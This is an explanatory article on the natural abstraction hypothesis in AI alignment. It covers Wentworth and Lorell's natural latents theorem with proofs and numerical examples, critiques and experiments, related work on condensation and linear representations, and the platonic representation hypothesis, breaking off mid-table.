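# Natural abstractions as a bridge between agency theory and interpretability

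## The natural abstraction hypothesis and the two fields it would connect

The natural abstraction hypothesis is a conjecture in AI alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. According to the hypothesis, many different learners in the same world come to use roughly the same high-level concepts, because the structure of the world favours those concepts over others. Such a concept, which summarises part of the world at a high level, is called a natural abstraction. "Tree" and "temperature" are typical candidates, since a person, an image classifier and perhaps an alien would each arrive at something close to them. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, has developed the idea since about 2020.

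The natural abstraction hypothesis could be useful to both agency theory and interpretability. Agency theorists ask what it means for a physical system to have a model of the world and a goal. To specify a goal, they need a way to refer to concepts inside a model. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside trained neural networks represent, but they cannot yet tell which parts of a network are its concepts. If natural abstractions exist and networks learn them, a person could find a familiar concept inside a network and write a goal in terms of it.

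### Pointing at a concept in someone else's model

Agency theorists often start from an idealised agent with a probabilistic model of the world and a utility function, which scores outcomes. Most of the variables in such a model are latent variables, which the agent does not observe directly but which explain what it does observe. For example, a person's eyes register light, and the person infers from the light that there is a tree. An agent's ontology is the full set of concepts it uses to model the world.

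Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* starts from the fact that people's preferences concern latent variables in their models of the world. Someone who plants a tree wants the actual tree to be healthy, and would not settle for a false belief that it was. But the gardener has no opinion about the quantum fields in that patch of garden, and the tree exists as a variable only in the gardener's model. The pointers problem is to find what in the environment, or in another agent's model, corresponds to such a variable, and to define "corresponds" precisely enough that an AI could use the result as its objective.

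The essay's main example is an AI that learns preferences by showing a person pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. In one world a genocide is under way in an obscure country, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world equal to an otherwise similar world at peace. When the pictures show mass graves, probably through a news broadcast, the person ranks the world low. The AI may conclude from these answers that people want mass killings kept out of the news. It has learned what affects the person's estimate of how good a world is, but the person cares about the victims.

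An obvious fix is to describe the AI's possible actions and ask the person to rank those. This runs into ontology identification, the problem of matching the concepts in one model to the concepts in another when nobody designed the two to fit. The essay's example is genetic engineering, which might have had no place in a premodern thinker's model of the world. Suppose an AI proposes to alter the genes of a medieval farmer's wheat. The farmer has concepts of wheat, seed and harvest but not of a gene, so a verdict on the proposal is weak evidence of whether the farmer would welcome the results. The AI predicts badly if it reasons in the farmer's ontology, but its own ontology may have no variables for the things the farmer cares about. In the 2022 update of *The Plan*, one of a series of posts on his research strategy, Wentworth treats ontology identification and the study of abstraction as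 the same problem, and reports that two other alignment theorists, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant, had arrived at it by early that year.

Some concepts have no counterpart in the world. A person can care about the happiness of ghosts, for example, even though ghosts don't exist. The concept of a tree is more likely to have a counterpart, because the pattern recurs all over the Earth and examining one tree helps predict what others will be like. This makes the pattern useful to any learner that has to predict well, whatever else its ontology contains.

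### What interpretability researchers can measure

When an image network receives a photograph of a dog, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. Together, the activations are the network's representation of the photograph. A feature is a component of that representation that researchers take to stand for one property of the input, such as the presence of a dog. The simplest candidate for a dog feature is a single neuron whose activation is high for dogs and low for everything else. Another candidate is a direction. A layer's activations can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and photographs of dogs may lie further along one direction in that space than other photographs do.

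A researcher can look for the concept by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads one property from the activations. The researcher collects activations for thousands of photographs, labels each "dog" or "no dog", and fits the classifier. A successful probe shows that the information is present in an easily readable form, but not that the network uses it. The probe may also be detecting things that often appear with dogs, such as leads and lawns. Steering tests whether the network uses the information. The researcher adds the supposed dog direction to the activations while the network runs and checks whether its behaviour changes accordingly, for instance whether a captioning model starts to mention dogs that are not in the picture.

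Unlike probes, sparse autoencoders don't need someone to supply the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. It approximates an activation vector x by a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, where each d is a direction in the dictionary and nearly all of the coefficients a are zero for any given input. A researcher then looks at which inputs activate each dictionary entry. The dictionary may have an entry for dogs, separate entries for poodles and wet noses, or an entry that responds both to dogs and to something apparently unrelated.

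Researchers call a unit of that last kind polysemantic, and single neurons often are. Units that respond to only one concept can also be hard to steer with. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) tested how well methods for splitting activations into features recover concepts that the researchers already knew. Individual features typically responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread across many features. Even in the study's idealised settings, steering a single feature often changed many concepts at once, although the features barely interacted with each other. A feature can therefore match "dog" on every correlational measure and still be a poor way to change what the network does about dogs.

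Wentworth argues in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) that researchers keep choosing an ontology for the network. They decide that its natural units are neurons, directions, or certain simple components of the weight matrices, mostly because these are easy to measure. In his view, polysemanticity is a symptom of the mismatch between the chosen units and the network's actual structure, which he sums up as "We Don't Get To Choose The Ontology". He compares the situation to a manager who splits a large job between teams that are supposed to consult each other only about the budget. Some jobs can be split cleanly, but the right places to split them depend on the job, and a manager who guesses gets teams that wreck each other's work while staying within budget.

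An obvious objection is that a network may have no clean units because the world it models is endlessly intricate. Wentworth gives several replies. One is that a network can seem beyond understanding because someone chose the wrong format for representing it. Someone who tries to represent a neural network as a decision tree, for example, will need an absurdly large tree and may blame the network rather than the format. He also argues that units need only be approximately right, provided the approximation holds everywhere, because disasters come from regions where it fails. Suppose a stated objective V never differs from the true objective U by more than ε. Then the option that scores best on V falls short of the best achievable U by at most 2ε, since V can overrate that option by up to ε and underrate a better one by up to ε.

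The argument about decision trees is right that failure with one choice of unit is only weak evidence that no good unit exists. But it gives no evidence that one does exist, and it makes the view hard to refute, because a defender can blame any disappointing result on the units. A method for deriving the units from the network and its training data would change this. In his own posts, Wentworth describes finding such a method as a central unsolved problem.

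### The hypothesis

The standard illustration, which Wentworth (2025) works through in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, is a gas in a sealed box. An observer measures the molecules' positions and velocities as precisely as possible, but a small error remains. Every collision multiplies the error. If each one made it ten times larger, an error in the twentieth decimal place would swamp the prediction after about twenty collisions. Soon the observer knows nothing useful about any individual molecule, but still knows the quantities that collisions cannot change: the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. From then on, the observer's best prediction is the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, the standard statistical spread of molecular speeds, calculated from those quantities. A superintelligence with far more precise instruments would reach the same limit a little later. Because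 the argument relies on the physics of the gas and hardly at all on the observer's mind, Wentworth expects very different minds to agree on the summary.

Let X be the detailed state of some chunk of the world and Y the state of anything far away from it. A summary f(X) is a good abstraction if P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)), meaning that someone who knows the summary would learn nothing more about distant things from the details. The hope is that f(X) is usually short. Wentworth's slides, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, hosted by the Topos Institute, give an example using the singular values of a covariance matrix, which measure how much of the variation lies along each independent direction. They run roughly 598,000, then 121, 0.19 and 0.001, so a single number captures nearly all of the variation.

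Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three subclaims. Abstractability is the claim that for most physical systems, the information relevant far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of learners find and use approximately the same summaries. These claims can fail separately. For example, machines might reliably find compact summaries that people mostly lack words for. Convergence also comes in degrees. A given domain may have one best set of concepts, or a few good sets, with different learners using different ones. The weaker version would still help interpretability researchers, who could search those few sets, but it would not guarantee that a particular network holds a particular human concept.

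In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, Wentworth supports the hypothesis with an argument from how children learn words, which requires no new experiments. There are 2^1,000,000 possible images of about a million bits, and hence 2^(2^1,000,000) ways of sorting them into "apple" and "not apple". One labelled example rules out half of these at best, so a learner with no preferences among them would need something like 2^1,000,000 examples. A baby needs one or two. Babies must therefore start with a very short list of candidate concepts, and natural abstractions would explain where the list comes from. The calculation proves that the list exists, but not that it comes from the structure of the world. It could also come from the brain design that babies share with the adults who coined the word, and neural networks don't have that design.

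The success of science gives similar support, because researchers in many fields have found that a handful of variables is enough to predict a system's behaviour, but a selection effect weakens this evidence. A reader replying to the 2025 update pointed out that nobody can explain intuitively why methanol freezes at −98°C and not at −96°C. The answer comes from experiment or from simulating the interacting molecules, and textbooks omit the details because no one could follow a diagram of them. If people write down explanations only where compact ones are possible, textbooks will make the world look more compressible than it is.

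*Natural Abstractions* (2023), an outside review of Wentworth's work by Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, separates the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from the Redundant Information Hypothesis, a specific mathematical description of what those abstractions are. In the gas, for example, an observer can estimate roughly the same temperature from many different small regions, so the information is redundant. Even if this description is wrong, learners could still converge on similar abstractions for some other reason. Experiments on whether networks learn similar abstractions test the claim of convergence but mostly don't test the mathematical description.

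### From shared concepts to a usable goal

Wentworth explains in yearly posts how he would use these ideas. The first, *The Plan* (2021), proposed to clear up the basic confusions about agency and then build an AI that learns human values and optimises for them, and gave this a better than even chance of working in time. The 2023 version relies on interpretability. Researchers would understand abstraction well enough to read a network's concepts reliably, look among those concepts for a good alignment target (whatever people want the system to pursue, such as the user's intention or human values), and write that target into the network's own planning process, which Wentworth calls retargeting the search. By the end of 2024 he put the chance of a good outcome below half, having given up hope that the rest of the field would soon take up the same problem. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*,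 an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work on the agenda.

For the strategy to work, five things have to be true.

1. The world has compact summaries of the kind the gas example illustrates. The evidence here is mathematical and physical: theorems about which information survives over long distances, and simulations in which a researcher can calculate what survives.
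2. Different learners find those summaries. Researchers test this by comparing the representations of separately trained networks, and by checking whether a concept found in one network still works when they carry it over to another.
3. Humans are among those learners. This calls for comparisons between networks and people, in how they sort things into categories, which things they judge similar, and how their brains respond.
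4. People can express a good alignment target in the shared concepts. The evidence has to come from looking for such targets inside networks and checking that they still mean the right thing in unfamiliar situations.
5. The system has a planning process that will accept the target. The relevant experiments look for planning inside networks and try to overwrite its goal.

Evidence for one of these does not carry over to the next. Two networks might have similar concepts of dogs that differ from people's, and both might share people's concept of dogs but lack a usable concept of what their users want. Shared concepts would not make ordinary training safe either. The 2023 post discusses the possibility that networks acquire human concepts unaided and that rewarding good behaviour then points them at the right ones. Wentworth expected the concepts to be there but still gave the approach only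 about a 10% chance of working. He wanted to select the target by hand because human raters make systematic errors, and a network that learns to predict their ratings perfectly also learns those errors.

The strongest doubts concern whether the targets of alignment are natural abstractions. Wentworth expects most of the things people care about to be natural abstractions, but he is less confident about human values themselves. In the 2022 update he stopped treating human values as the only target worth aiming for and added candidates such as corrigibility, roughly an AI's readiness to let people correct it, and "Do What I Mean". He called it an empirical question which of them a network's internal language can naturally express. Little of the theory deals with concepts like these. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a June 2026 introduction to the subject, observes that its worked examples are mostly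 gases, dogs and trees, and very rarely anything like friendship or goodness. Another reader of the 2025 update argued that the gap is one of principle, because "love" and "humour" may depend on how human minds are built, and a machine built differently would then have little use for them. People's values may also change on reflection in ways that depend on how their minds are built. The gas argument does not answer this objection, because it works by leaving out how the observer is built.

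Retargeting also assumes that a network plans by searching for ways to reach an explicitly represented goal. Shared concepts do not imply this, and a network with excellent concepts but no such search would have nowhere to insert a new target. In the 2023 post, retargeting depends on trained systems tending to develop general-purpose search. If they do not, Wentworth still expects a theory of abstraction to remove the main obstacle to powerful interpretability, and other uses would have to follow from that.

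## Natural latents: when one agent's concepts can be translated into another's

Two models can make exactly the same predictions and still have completely different latent variables. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine raised this problem for scientific theories in the 1970s. It also applies to neural networks, since a network that predicts the world as well as a person does might still lack the person's concepts. In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and his research partner David Lorell state two conditions that a latent variable has to meet to avoid this problem, and prove that no weaker conditions would do.

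The theorem is about two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both models include the observables X₁ and X₂, such as the detailed states of two distant regions of a gas, and assign the same probability to every combination of their values. Alice's model uses a latent variable A to explain how the observables are related, and Bob's uses a latent variable B. Alice doesn't know what B is, but she wants a guarantee that A is a function of B, so that anyone who knew the value of B could work out the value of A. If Alice is a person and Bob is a network, the guarantee would mean that the information in the person's concept is somewhere in the network's latent variables.

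### Mediation and redundancy

A latent M mediates between X₁ and X₂ if the two observables are independent once M is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | M) = P(X₁ | M) · P(X₂ | M)

Rolls of a die with an unknown bias are the usual example. To someone who doesn't know the bias, a run of sixes makes further sixes more likely. Once they know the bias, earlier rolls don't help them predict later ones, so the bias mediates between the rolls. Wentworth and Lorell require both A and B to mediate, because a good model should explain everything that connects the observables.

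A variable R is redundant if you can work it out from either observable alone, so that R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. For example, a bicycle's colour is roughly redundant across small patches of a photograph of the bicycle, since each patch shows it.

A natural latent meets both conditions. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is one, because it can be worked out from either of two well-separated regions, and the regions have nothing else in common. The temperature combined with the position of one molecule in the first region is not a natural latent. The pair still mediates, but it is not redundant, because nobody could work out the molecule's position from the second region. The colour of the bicycle is redundant but does not mediate, because patches of the photograph also share the lighting, which still connects them once the colour of the paint is known.

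Real cases meet both conditions only approximately, so each condition needs a measure of error. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. The redundancy error is H(R | X₁) or H(R | X₂), the uncertainty about R that remains after seeing only one observable. The mediation error is I(X₁; X₂ | M), the information X₁ and X₂ still carry about each other after M is known. Both errors are zero when the conditions hold exactly.

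### Why a mediator determines every redundant variable

The central result is that if M mediates between the observables and R is redundant across them, then R is a function of M. Roughly, this is because X₁ and X₂ each contain all the information in R, and they share only the information they get through M.

The exact case has a short proof when the variables are discrete. Fix a value m of the mediator and a value r of the redundant variable, and let p be the probability that R = r given that M = m. The observables are independent given m, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too, and the probability that both equal r is p². But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) always equal R, so this probability is also p. Therefore p² = p, which means p is either 0 or 1. Every value of R is either impossible or certain once M is known, so M determines R.

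The approximate case takes a little more work. Let ε₀ be the mediation error of M, and let ε₁ and ε₂ be the uncertainty about R that remains after seeing X₁ alone and X₂ alone. The uncertainty about R given M splits into a part that X₁ would remove and a part that it would not:

H(R | M) = I(R; X₁ | M) + H(R | M, X₁)

The last term is at most ε₁, because X₁ alone already leaves no more uncertainty than that. For the other term, note that the information X₁ carries about R cannot exceed the information it carries about R and X₂ together:

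I(R; X₁ | M) ≤ I(X₂; X₁ | M) + I(R; X₁ | M, X₂) ≤ ε₀ + ε₂

Adding the two gives H(R | M) ≤ ε₀ + ε₁ + ε₂, so small errors in the conditions produce only a small error in the conclusion. Wentworth and Lorell derive their bound differently, using rules for combining Bayes nets, diagrams of how a probability distribution factorises. They use a single redundancy error for both observables, so their bound is the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error.

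### The guarantee, and why only natural latents carry it

Suppose Alice's latent, A, is natural and therefore redundant. Bob's latent, B, mediates by assumption, and any mediating latent determines a redundant one, so B determines A. Although A belongs to Alice's model, its value is also defined in Bob's, because redundancy makes A a function of X₁, which both models contain.

More surprisingly, the converse also holds. If Alice's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂, and every latent Bob is allowed to use determines it, then Alice's latent must be natural. Bob is allowed to use X₁ itself, because X₁ mediates between X₁ and X₂. Once X₁ is known, it has no remaining uncertainty that could be correlated with X₂. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁. Bob can also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well. That makes it redundant, and since it also mediates, it is natural.

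This half of the proof depends on Bob using the complete state of half the gas as his "concept". Such a concept doesn't summarise anything, and no learner with limited memory would use it. If Alice could assume that Bob's latents were compact, she might have a guarantee for some latents that are not natural. Wentworth and Lorell allow for this, and claim only that natural latents are the most general option without further constraints.

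The theorem implies that a natural latent is the smallest mediator, since every other mediator determines it, and the largest redundant variable, since it determines every other redundant variable. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each latent determines the other, so the two are the same concept under different labels.

Wentworth and Lorell use these facts to argue that different learners will tend to converge. A system that must predict some observables from others, but can pass along only limited information, benefits from keeping the smallest mediator, while one whose conclusions must not depend on any single input benefits from tracking what is redundant. The argument is plausible but informal, and they have not proved that gradient descent, the usual training method for neural networks, produces either kind of system.

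They also suggest a use in science. Someone working within an old theory cannot know what variables its successor will have. But if the old theory predicts two parts of the world correctly, and the new one explains everything that connects those parts, the old theory's natural latents can still be recovered from the new one, much as Newtonian gravity can be recovered from general relativity.

Bob's latent is guaranteed to determine Alice's, but it may also contain much more information, so hers need not determine his. In the extreme case, Bob's latent could be everything a network computes about a scene. Alice's concept would be a function of all that computation, but she would have learned almost nothing about where in the network to look for it.

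### Two coins and a noisy copy

In Wentworth and Lorell's numerical example, Carol has a coin with an unknown bias, and she considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is whichever side came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, because all the flips are independent given the bias.

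The median of the first batch is nearly redundant. Anyone with the first batch can calculate it, and anyone with only the second can usually guess it, because the two medians differ only if the bias is close to one half. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median. A rough calculation agrees. A batch of 1,000 flips locates the bias to within about 0.03, so the other batch's median is in real doubt only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half. That happens about 6 per cent of the time and leaves about one bit of uncertainty, which averages to about 0.06 bits.

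According to the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, of uncertainty about Carol's median. The median has one bit of entropy to begin with, so knowing the bias removes at least 88 per cent of the uncertainty. Because the redundancy error for the first batch is zero, keeping the two errors separate removes the factor of two and lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. The true figure is about 0.04 bits, according to a direct estimate that is not in the paper.

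A much simpler system behaves worse in the following calculation, which is not from the paper either. Let X₁ be a fair bit and let X₂ be a copy of it that is flipped with probability 0.1. Alice might take X₁ as her latent. It mediates perfectly, but someone who sees only X₂ still has 0.469 bits of uncertainty about it, nearly half of the one bit it contains. She might instead take a constant. The redundancy error is then zero because anyone can work out a constant from either observable, but the mediation error is the full 0.531 bits that the two observables share, because a constant explains none of it. Neither candidate is close to natural, though another latent, such as a hidden bit that both observables copy imperfectly, might balance the two errors better.

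The two systems differ because Carol's batches are large. A single flip carries little information, but the noise averages out over a thousand flips, so two batches usually agree. Wentworth and Lorell generally recommend grouping observables like this, partly because their error bound gets worse as the number of separate observables grows. Grouping also helps with ordinary concepts. One dog may have three legs, so nobody could work out the general properties of dogs from a single animal, but two random sets of a thousand dogs would lead to nearly the same conclusions.

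### When no natural latent exists

Exact natural latents are rare. An exact latent R requires that some feature of X₁ always equals some feature of X₂, so that R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), and that the observables are independent given R. The noisy copy has no exact natural latent. All four combinations of the two bits can occur, so the only feature that always matches is a constant, and the bits are still dependent given a constant. Most of the cases that interest Wentworth and Lorell are approximate.

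It is not always clear how approximate a natural latent is. They give the bias of a die as an example of a natural latent between two sets of 500 rolls, but only as an intuition, and they do not calculate the errors. The bias is a set of real numbers, and no finite number of rolls determines it exactly. Alice could round it. If she rounds finely, the two sets of rolls will often give different rounded values, which spoils redundancy. If she rounds coarsely, each set still carries some information about where the bias lies within the rounding interval, which spoils mediation.

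An earlier version of the theory had a looser condition that allowed for randomness. It required only that once someone has seen one observable, the other adds nothing about the latent. Wentworth and Lorell call latents that meet this condition stochastic. They call latents deterministic if they meet the stricter condition, under which each observable must determine the latent. They preferred the deterministic version because it gives a cleaner guarantee of translation, but feared that it would cover fewer real cases. When they published the online version of *Natural Latents*, they announced a proof that wherever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, an approximate deterministic one exists too. They later added a note that the proof had a fatal flaw and that the problem was still open, although the exact case is easy. The translation theorem does not depend on that proof, but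 without it, nobody knows whether the strict conditions leave out systems that the looser ones would have covered.

Redundancy is also a strange condition to impose on very small parts. No single atom in a dog shows whether it belongs to a dog or a cat, although all the atoms together do. A natural fix is to require that any random 2 per cent of the atoms be enough to tell. But there are variables in which any 2 per cent reveals everything and any smaller portion reveals nothing, and these meet the new condition without behaving like an ordinary concept. Each variable in this construction must hold an enormous amount of information, so limiting how much each can hold might rule it out.

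### What Alice and Bob must already share

The theorem assumes that two agents agree exactly on the probabilities of the two observable variables, though they may disagree about the rest of the world. This is the one assumption that Wentworth and Lorell do not relax. It matters if Bob is much more capable than Alice. A network that predicts protein folding or the weather better than any person does so by assigning different probabilities than people do, and the theorem as it stands does not cover those variables.

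Alice and Bob also have to divide the world into X₁ and X₂ in the same way. Jenner, Lang and Chan, in their 2023 review of Wentworth's work, had already shown that the choice of variables can determine which information is redundant. Suppose two particles on a line are always either both to the left of some point or both to the right of it. If the observables are the two positions, the side is redundant, because either position reveals it. But physicists often describe the same pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. The side is then no longer redundant, because the distance doesn't reveal it.

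Wentworth replied that physics supplies a preferred division into observables. Causes act locally, so the natural observables are small patches of space and time, and it makes no sense to use variables that blend the states of distant patches. Jenner was not convinced, because physicists reasonably use the centre of mass, which blends distant particles. Wentworth's answer works best for gases and photographs, where the patches are obvious. It is harder to say what the two observables would be for a concept like friendship.

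### The Telephone Theorem and condensation

Natural latents grew out of an earlier attempt to describe what information survives over long distances. Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* compares the world to the children's game in which a whispered message gets garbled as it passes down a line. Let X₀ be the state of a source, and let X₁, X₂ and so on be the states of successive layers around it, each of which depends on the source only through the layer before. The information that the layers carry about the source can never increase from one layer to the next or fall below zero, so it must level off. Where it has levelled off, two successive layers support the same conclusions about the source, so some quantity passes between them unchanged.

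In Wentworth's summary, information that is not perfectly conserved is completely lost. For example, if each layer copies a bit from the one before and flips it with probability 0.1, the first copy carries 0.531 bits about the original, and the tenth carries only about 0.008. A bit that every layer copied without error would stay intact through any number of layers.

This result is mathematically modest and holds only in the limit of infinite distance. Jenner, Lang and Chan pointed out that most useful concepts apply at intermediate distances. The speed of a rotating gear, for example, matters to someone a few feet away but is irrelevant in another galaxy. Wentworth agreed, and later admitted that the finite case was harder than he had expected. The natural latent theorem is in large part his answer to this objection, since it has explicit error bounds and applies at any distance. The two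 results fit together because, in the terms of the 2025 update, information that travels far must be redundant across many places and times, and if it also mediates between them, it is all the information that travels.

Sam Eisenstat has developed a rival formalism called condensation. In his review *Condensation*, Abram Demski writes that condensation's goals and methods resemble Wentworth's, and contrasts it with Claude Shannon's information theory. Shannon asked how briefly someone can encode data if they will need all of it later. In condensation, an agent usually needs only part of the data at a time, so it also matters how the data are divided up. A compressed file of a national census takes little space, but someone has to unpack all of it to find the population of one street. With separate tables for each district, they could look up the figure immediately, though the tables would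 take more space.

Demski's follow-up, *condensation and relevance*, uses the physical meanings of the words to contrast compression, which mashes everything together, with condensation, which sorts it into droplets. A good condensation lets the agent answer a typical question from a few droplets, and it includes an index of which droplet contributes to what. Another introduction, *elementary condensation*, gives the main result, which is roughly that there is a right answer to which concepts are in the data, and that any two agents who divide the data well enough will agree on it.

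The two theories would therefore support the same hypothesis from different starting points. Wentworth and Lorell test one proposed latent against a given pair of observables. Eisenstat assesses a whole collection of latents together, by how efficiently an agent can answer questions with them. That is closer to what an ontology is, since agents have many concepts. But it replaces one arbitrary choice with another, because the efficiency of a set of concepts depends on which questions the agent expects.

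### Trying the theory on networks

This mathematics does not cover how a network encodes a latent. Jenner, Lang and Chan gave an extreme example. If someone scrambles a message with a cryptographic function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and no information is lost, the result contains everything in the original but nobody can read it. Two agents could share every natural latent in this sense and have no workable way to translate between their concepts. People who hope that shared concepts will make alignment easier are assuming that translation is easy in practice. Wentworth fully accepted the point and said that encoding had become his main subject that month. The 2025 paper does not resolve the problem, and the 2025 update still lists representation among the open problems.

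The reviewers' other main complaint was a lack of experiments. Wentworth regards the natural abstraction hypothesis as an empirical claim and originally developed the theory to test it, but almost two years after he announced that project, there had been no major test. He replied that he was trying to reach the right definitions quickly, not to build a case for academic critics, and that he ran experiments only when he expected to learn from them. The previous summer, he had run some simple checks on small networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. These used the older idea of information at a distance, since natural latents did not exist yet.

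Wentworth and Lorell made a larger attempt in late 2023, which Wentworth describes in *The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024). They tried to build an image editor on top of an ordinary image-generating network by finding natural latents inside the network and letting users change them. If natural latents match human concepts, the edits should feel like direct changes to things in the picture. They took the easiest and crudest option at every step, hoping it might work or that they would at least learn from its failure. After three to four months it did not work well, and they had learned very little from it. Wentworth calls the project a pretty major mistake.

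When a reader asked about the earlier digit experiment, which he had once described more favourably, he said the results had been about equally good. His standard had changed, since on digits he had been content to move anything in any natural way, and now he wanted to move one person's head. The failure is weak evidence against the theory, because a crude implementation could fail even if the theory were correct. But any failed shortcut could be excused this way, and the excuse would be more persuasive if a careful implementation had succeeded. Wentworth and Lorell also spent several weeks on fluid mechanics, where a simulator that found its own summary variables would be valuable and easy to judge, but that work had produced nothing notable by the end of 2024 either.

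Wentworth's choice of image networks started an argument with interpretability researchers in the comments on *The Plan − 2024 Update*. He thinks the field's focus on language models is a mistake because text consists of symbols that people have already abstracted from the world. A statistical pattern connecting the words "human" and "dog" is therefore far from any fact about humans and dogs. A network that generates photographs has to construct a dog from pixels, and a researcher who follows that process learns how the concept relates to the physical animal. He said he cares about whether an AI kills the physical humans, not whether something writes the words.

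Wentworth's critics replied that images are messy. A photograph is a grid of coloured dots that changes with camera angle and lighting, while text is much more directly connected to the concepts people use. Wentworth saw this as a reason to study images, because he wants to understand how to get from dots to concepts. Another critic thought the choice of data hardly matters, because the laws that govern when networks become modular, or what they can learn at all, should be much the same for any rich domain. Some added that interpretability methods work better on larger and more capable models, which are mostly language models, but others doubted this.

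The two sides want to learn different things from networks. The critics are probably right that either kind of data will do for learning how networks work, and language models are the systems people most need to understand. But Wentworth has the better argument if the aim is to discover which abstractions the physical world contains. He can fairly say that interpretability eventually needs both kinds of knowledge, since a researcher who finds a structure inside a network still has to know what it refers to.

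### Two routes from here

The 2025 update divides the remaining work into two programmes. In the "territory-first" programme, researchers look for properties of physical systems that make certain summaries the best ones for any observer, as in the gas example. Wentworth counts natural latents as the main success of this approach but lists three gaps. Natural latents identify which variables belong in a high-level description, but not the laws that connect them. They do not explain why engineers and scientists so often describe systems with diagrams of components and connections, or show whether that format would suit every system. And knowing all of a system's natural latents is not enough to generate a realistic sample of its fine detail.

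In the "mind-first" programme, researchers train networks of several designs on images or video and check whether they learn similar representations. A more ambitious aim is to find general laws for how patterns in data become structures in a network. With such laws, researchers could use a trained network to identify the world's natural abstractions without defining them beforehand. Wentworth describes this programme as much less developed than the other.

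He expects it to need something like singular learning theory, a mathematical account of what a learner picks up from data. One reader objected that the standard theory describes an ideal Bayesian learner, which in effect considers every possible setting of the network at once, whereas real training moves from one setting to the next in small steps. If a solution has 1,000 parts and is useless until all of them are in place, the reader estimated that training would need something like e^(1000c) steps to find it, where c is some constant. In practice, training would never find it. If the network could learn the same solution in pieces of at most 50 parts, with each piece useful on its own, the figure would be about e^(50c). The argument is not rigorous, but if it is right, a concept can be the best summary available even if training cannot reach it. The natural latent theorem does not cover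 this case because it assumes that both agents have finished learning.

Some recent work in neuroscience and machine learning studies the encoding problem without natural latents. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) study networks that are given objects with two properties, shape and colour. They measure the direction in activation space that separates squares from circles, once among red objects and once among blue ones, and take the cosine of the angle between the two directions. A cosine of 1 means that the network represents shape along the same direction for every colour.

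For a simplified linear network, they calculate the score exactly throughout training. Let ν₁ be the strength of the interaction between shape and colour in the inputs relative to the strength of shape alone, and let ν₂ be the same ratio for the outputs the network must learn. With s = √(ν₁ν₂), the score ends at (1 − s)/(1 + s). If the outputs involve no interaction, then s = 0, so the score ends at 1 and the network has one clean direction. If both ratios are a quarter, the score ends at 0.6. They also trained a deeper, nonlinear network on pictures of simple 3D objects. Its score did not approach its final value steadily, and it levelled off well below 1.

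These scores matter to anyone using probes, because a probe that learns to recognise shape from red objects makes more mistakes on blue ones as the score falls, even though the network may have complete information about the shape of both. So even when two networks share a concept, how each one stores it can depend on the training data, the task and the depth of the network. Yang and colleagues proved that in their setting the nonlinear step at the end of a layer weakens the alignment, and they found the same effect in two large open models, DINOv3 for images and Gemma 4 for language. Removing the nonlinearity improved the alignment and made probes more reliable on unfamiliar cases.

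## Vision and language models: the platonic representation hypothesis

The natural latent theorem specifies when one model's concept determines another's, but it does not predict which concepts a trained network will have. Researchers can investigate that by comparing networks that have little in common, such as one trained only on images and one trained only on text. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever type of data they learn from. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of objects, much as networks see only photographs or captions of the world.

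The platonic representation hypothesis is close to Wentworth's claim that different learners find the same summaries of the world, but it is easier to measure because it concerns which inputs a network represents as similar. A network with a concept of dogs will tend to place photographs of dogs near each other, so evidence about similarity is some evidence about concepts.

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models that differed in design, training data and objective. They tested each model on 19 image-classification tasks and counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80 per cent of the best performance on it. The representations of models that solved many tasks were much more alike than those of models that solved few. Some of the 78 had been trained only on synthetic images, so differences in training data may account for part of this pattern. Comparing vision models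 with language models is a harder test, because the two never receive the same input.

### Scoring two models by their neighbours

The activations of two networks can't be compared number by number, because one network may have 768 dimensions and the other 4,096, and even networks of equal width don't share axes. Huh and colleagues therefore compare relations between inputs. They take n items, each an image with its caption, and give the images to the vision model and the captions to the language model. Each model then produces an n × n table of similarities, called a kernel, in which the entry K(i, j) is the inner product of the activation vectors for items i and j.

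The mutual nearest-neighbour score uses only the closest items in each table. Let S(i) be the k items nearest to item i in the vision model, and let T(i) be the k items nearest to it in the language model. The score is the average of |S(i) ∩ T(i)| / k over all items. It is 1 if every item has the same neighbours in both models and 0 if no item has any neighbour in common.

Here is an invented example with five items and k = 2. The photographs show a dog in a field, a sheep in a field, a wolf in snow, a tractor in a field and a snowplough in snow.

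| Item | Nearest in the vision model | Nearest in the language model | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | sheep, wolf | wolf, sheep | 1 |
| Sheep | dog, tractor | dog, wolf | 0.5 |
| Wolf | dog, snowplough | dog, sheep | 0.5 |
| Tractor | snowplough, sheep | snowplough, sheep | 1 |
| Snowplough | tractor, wolf | tractor, sheep | 0.5 |

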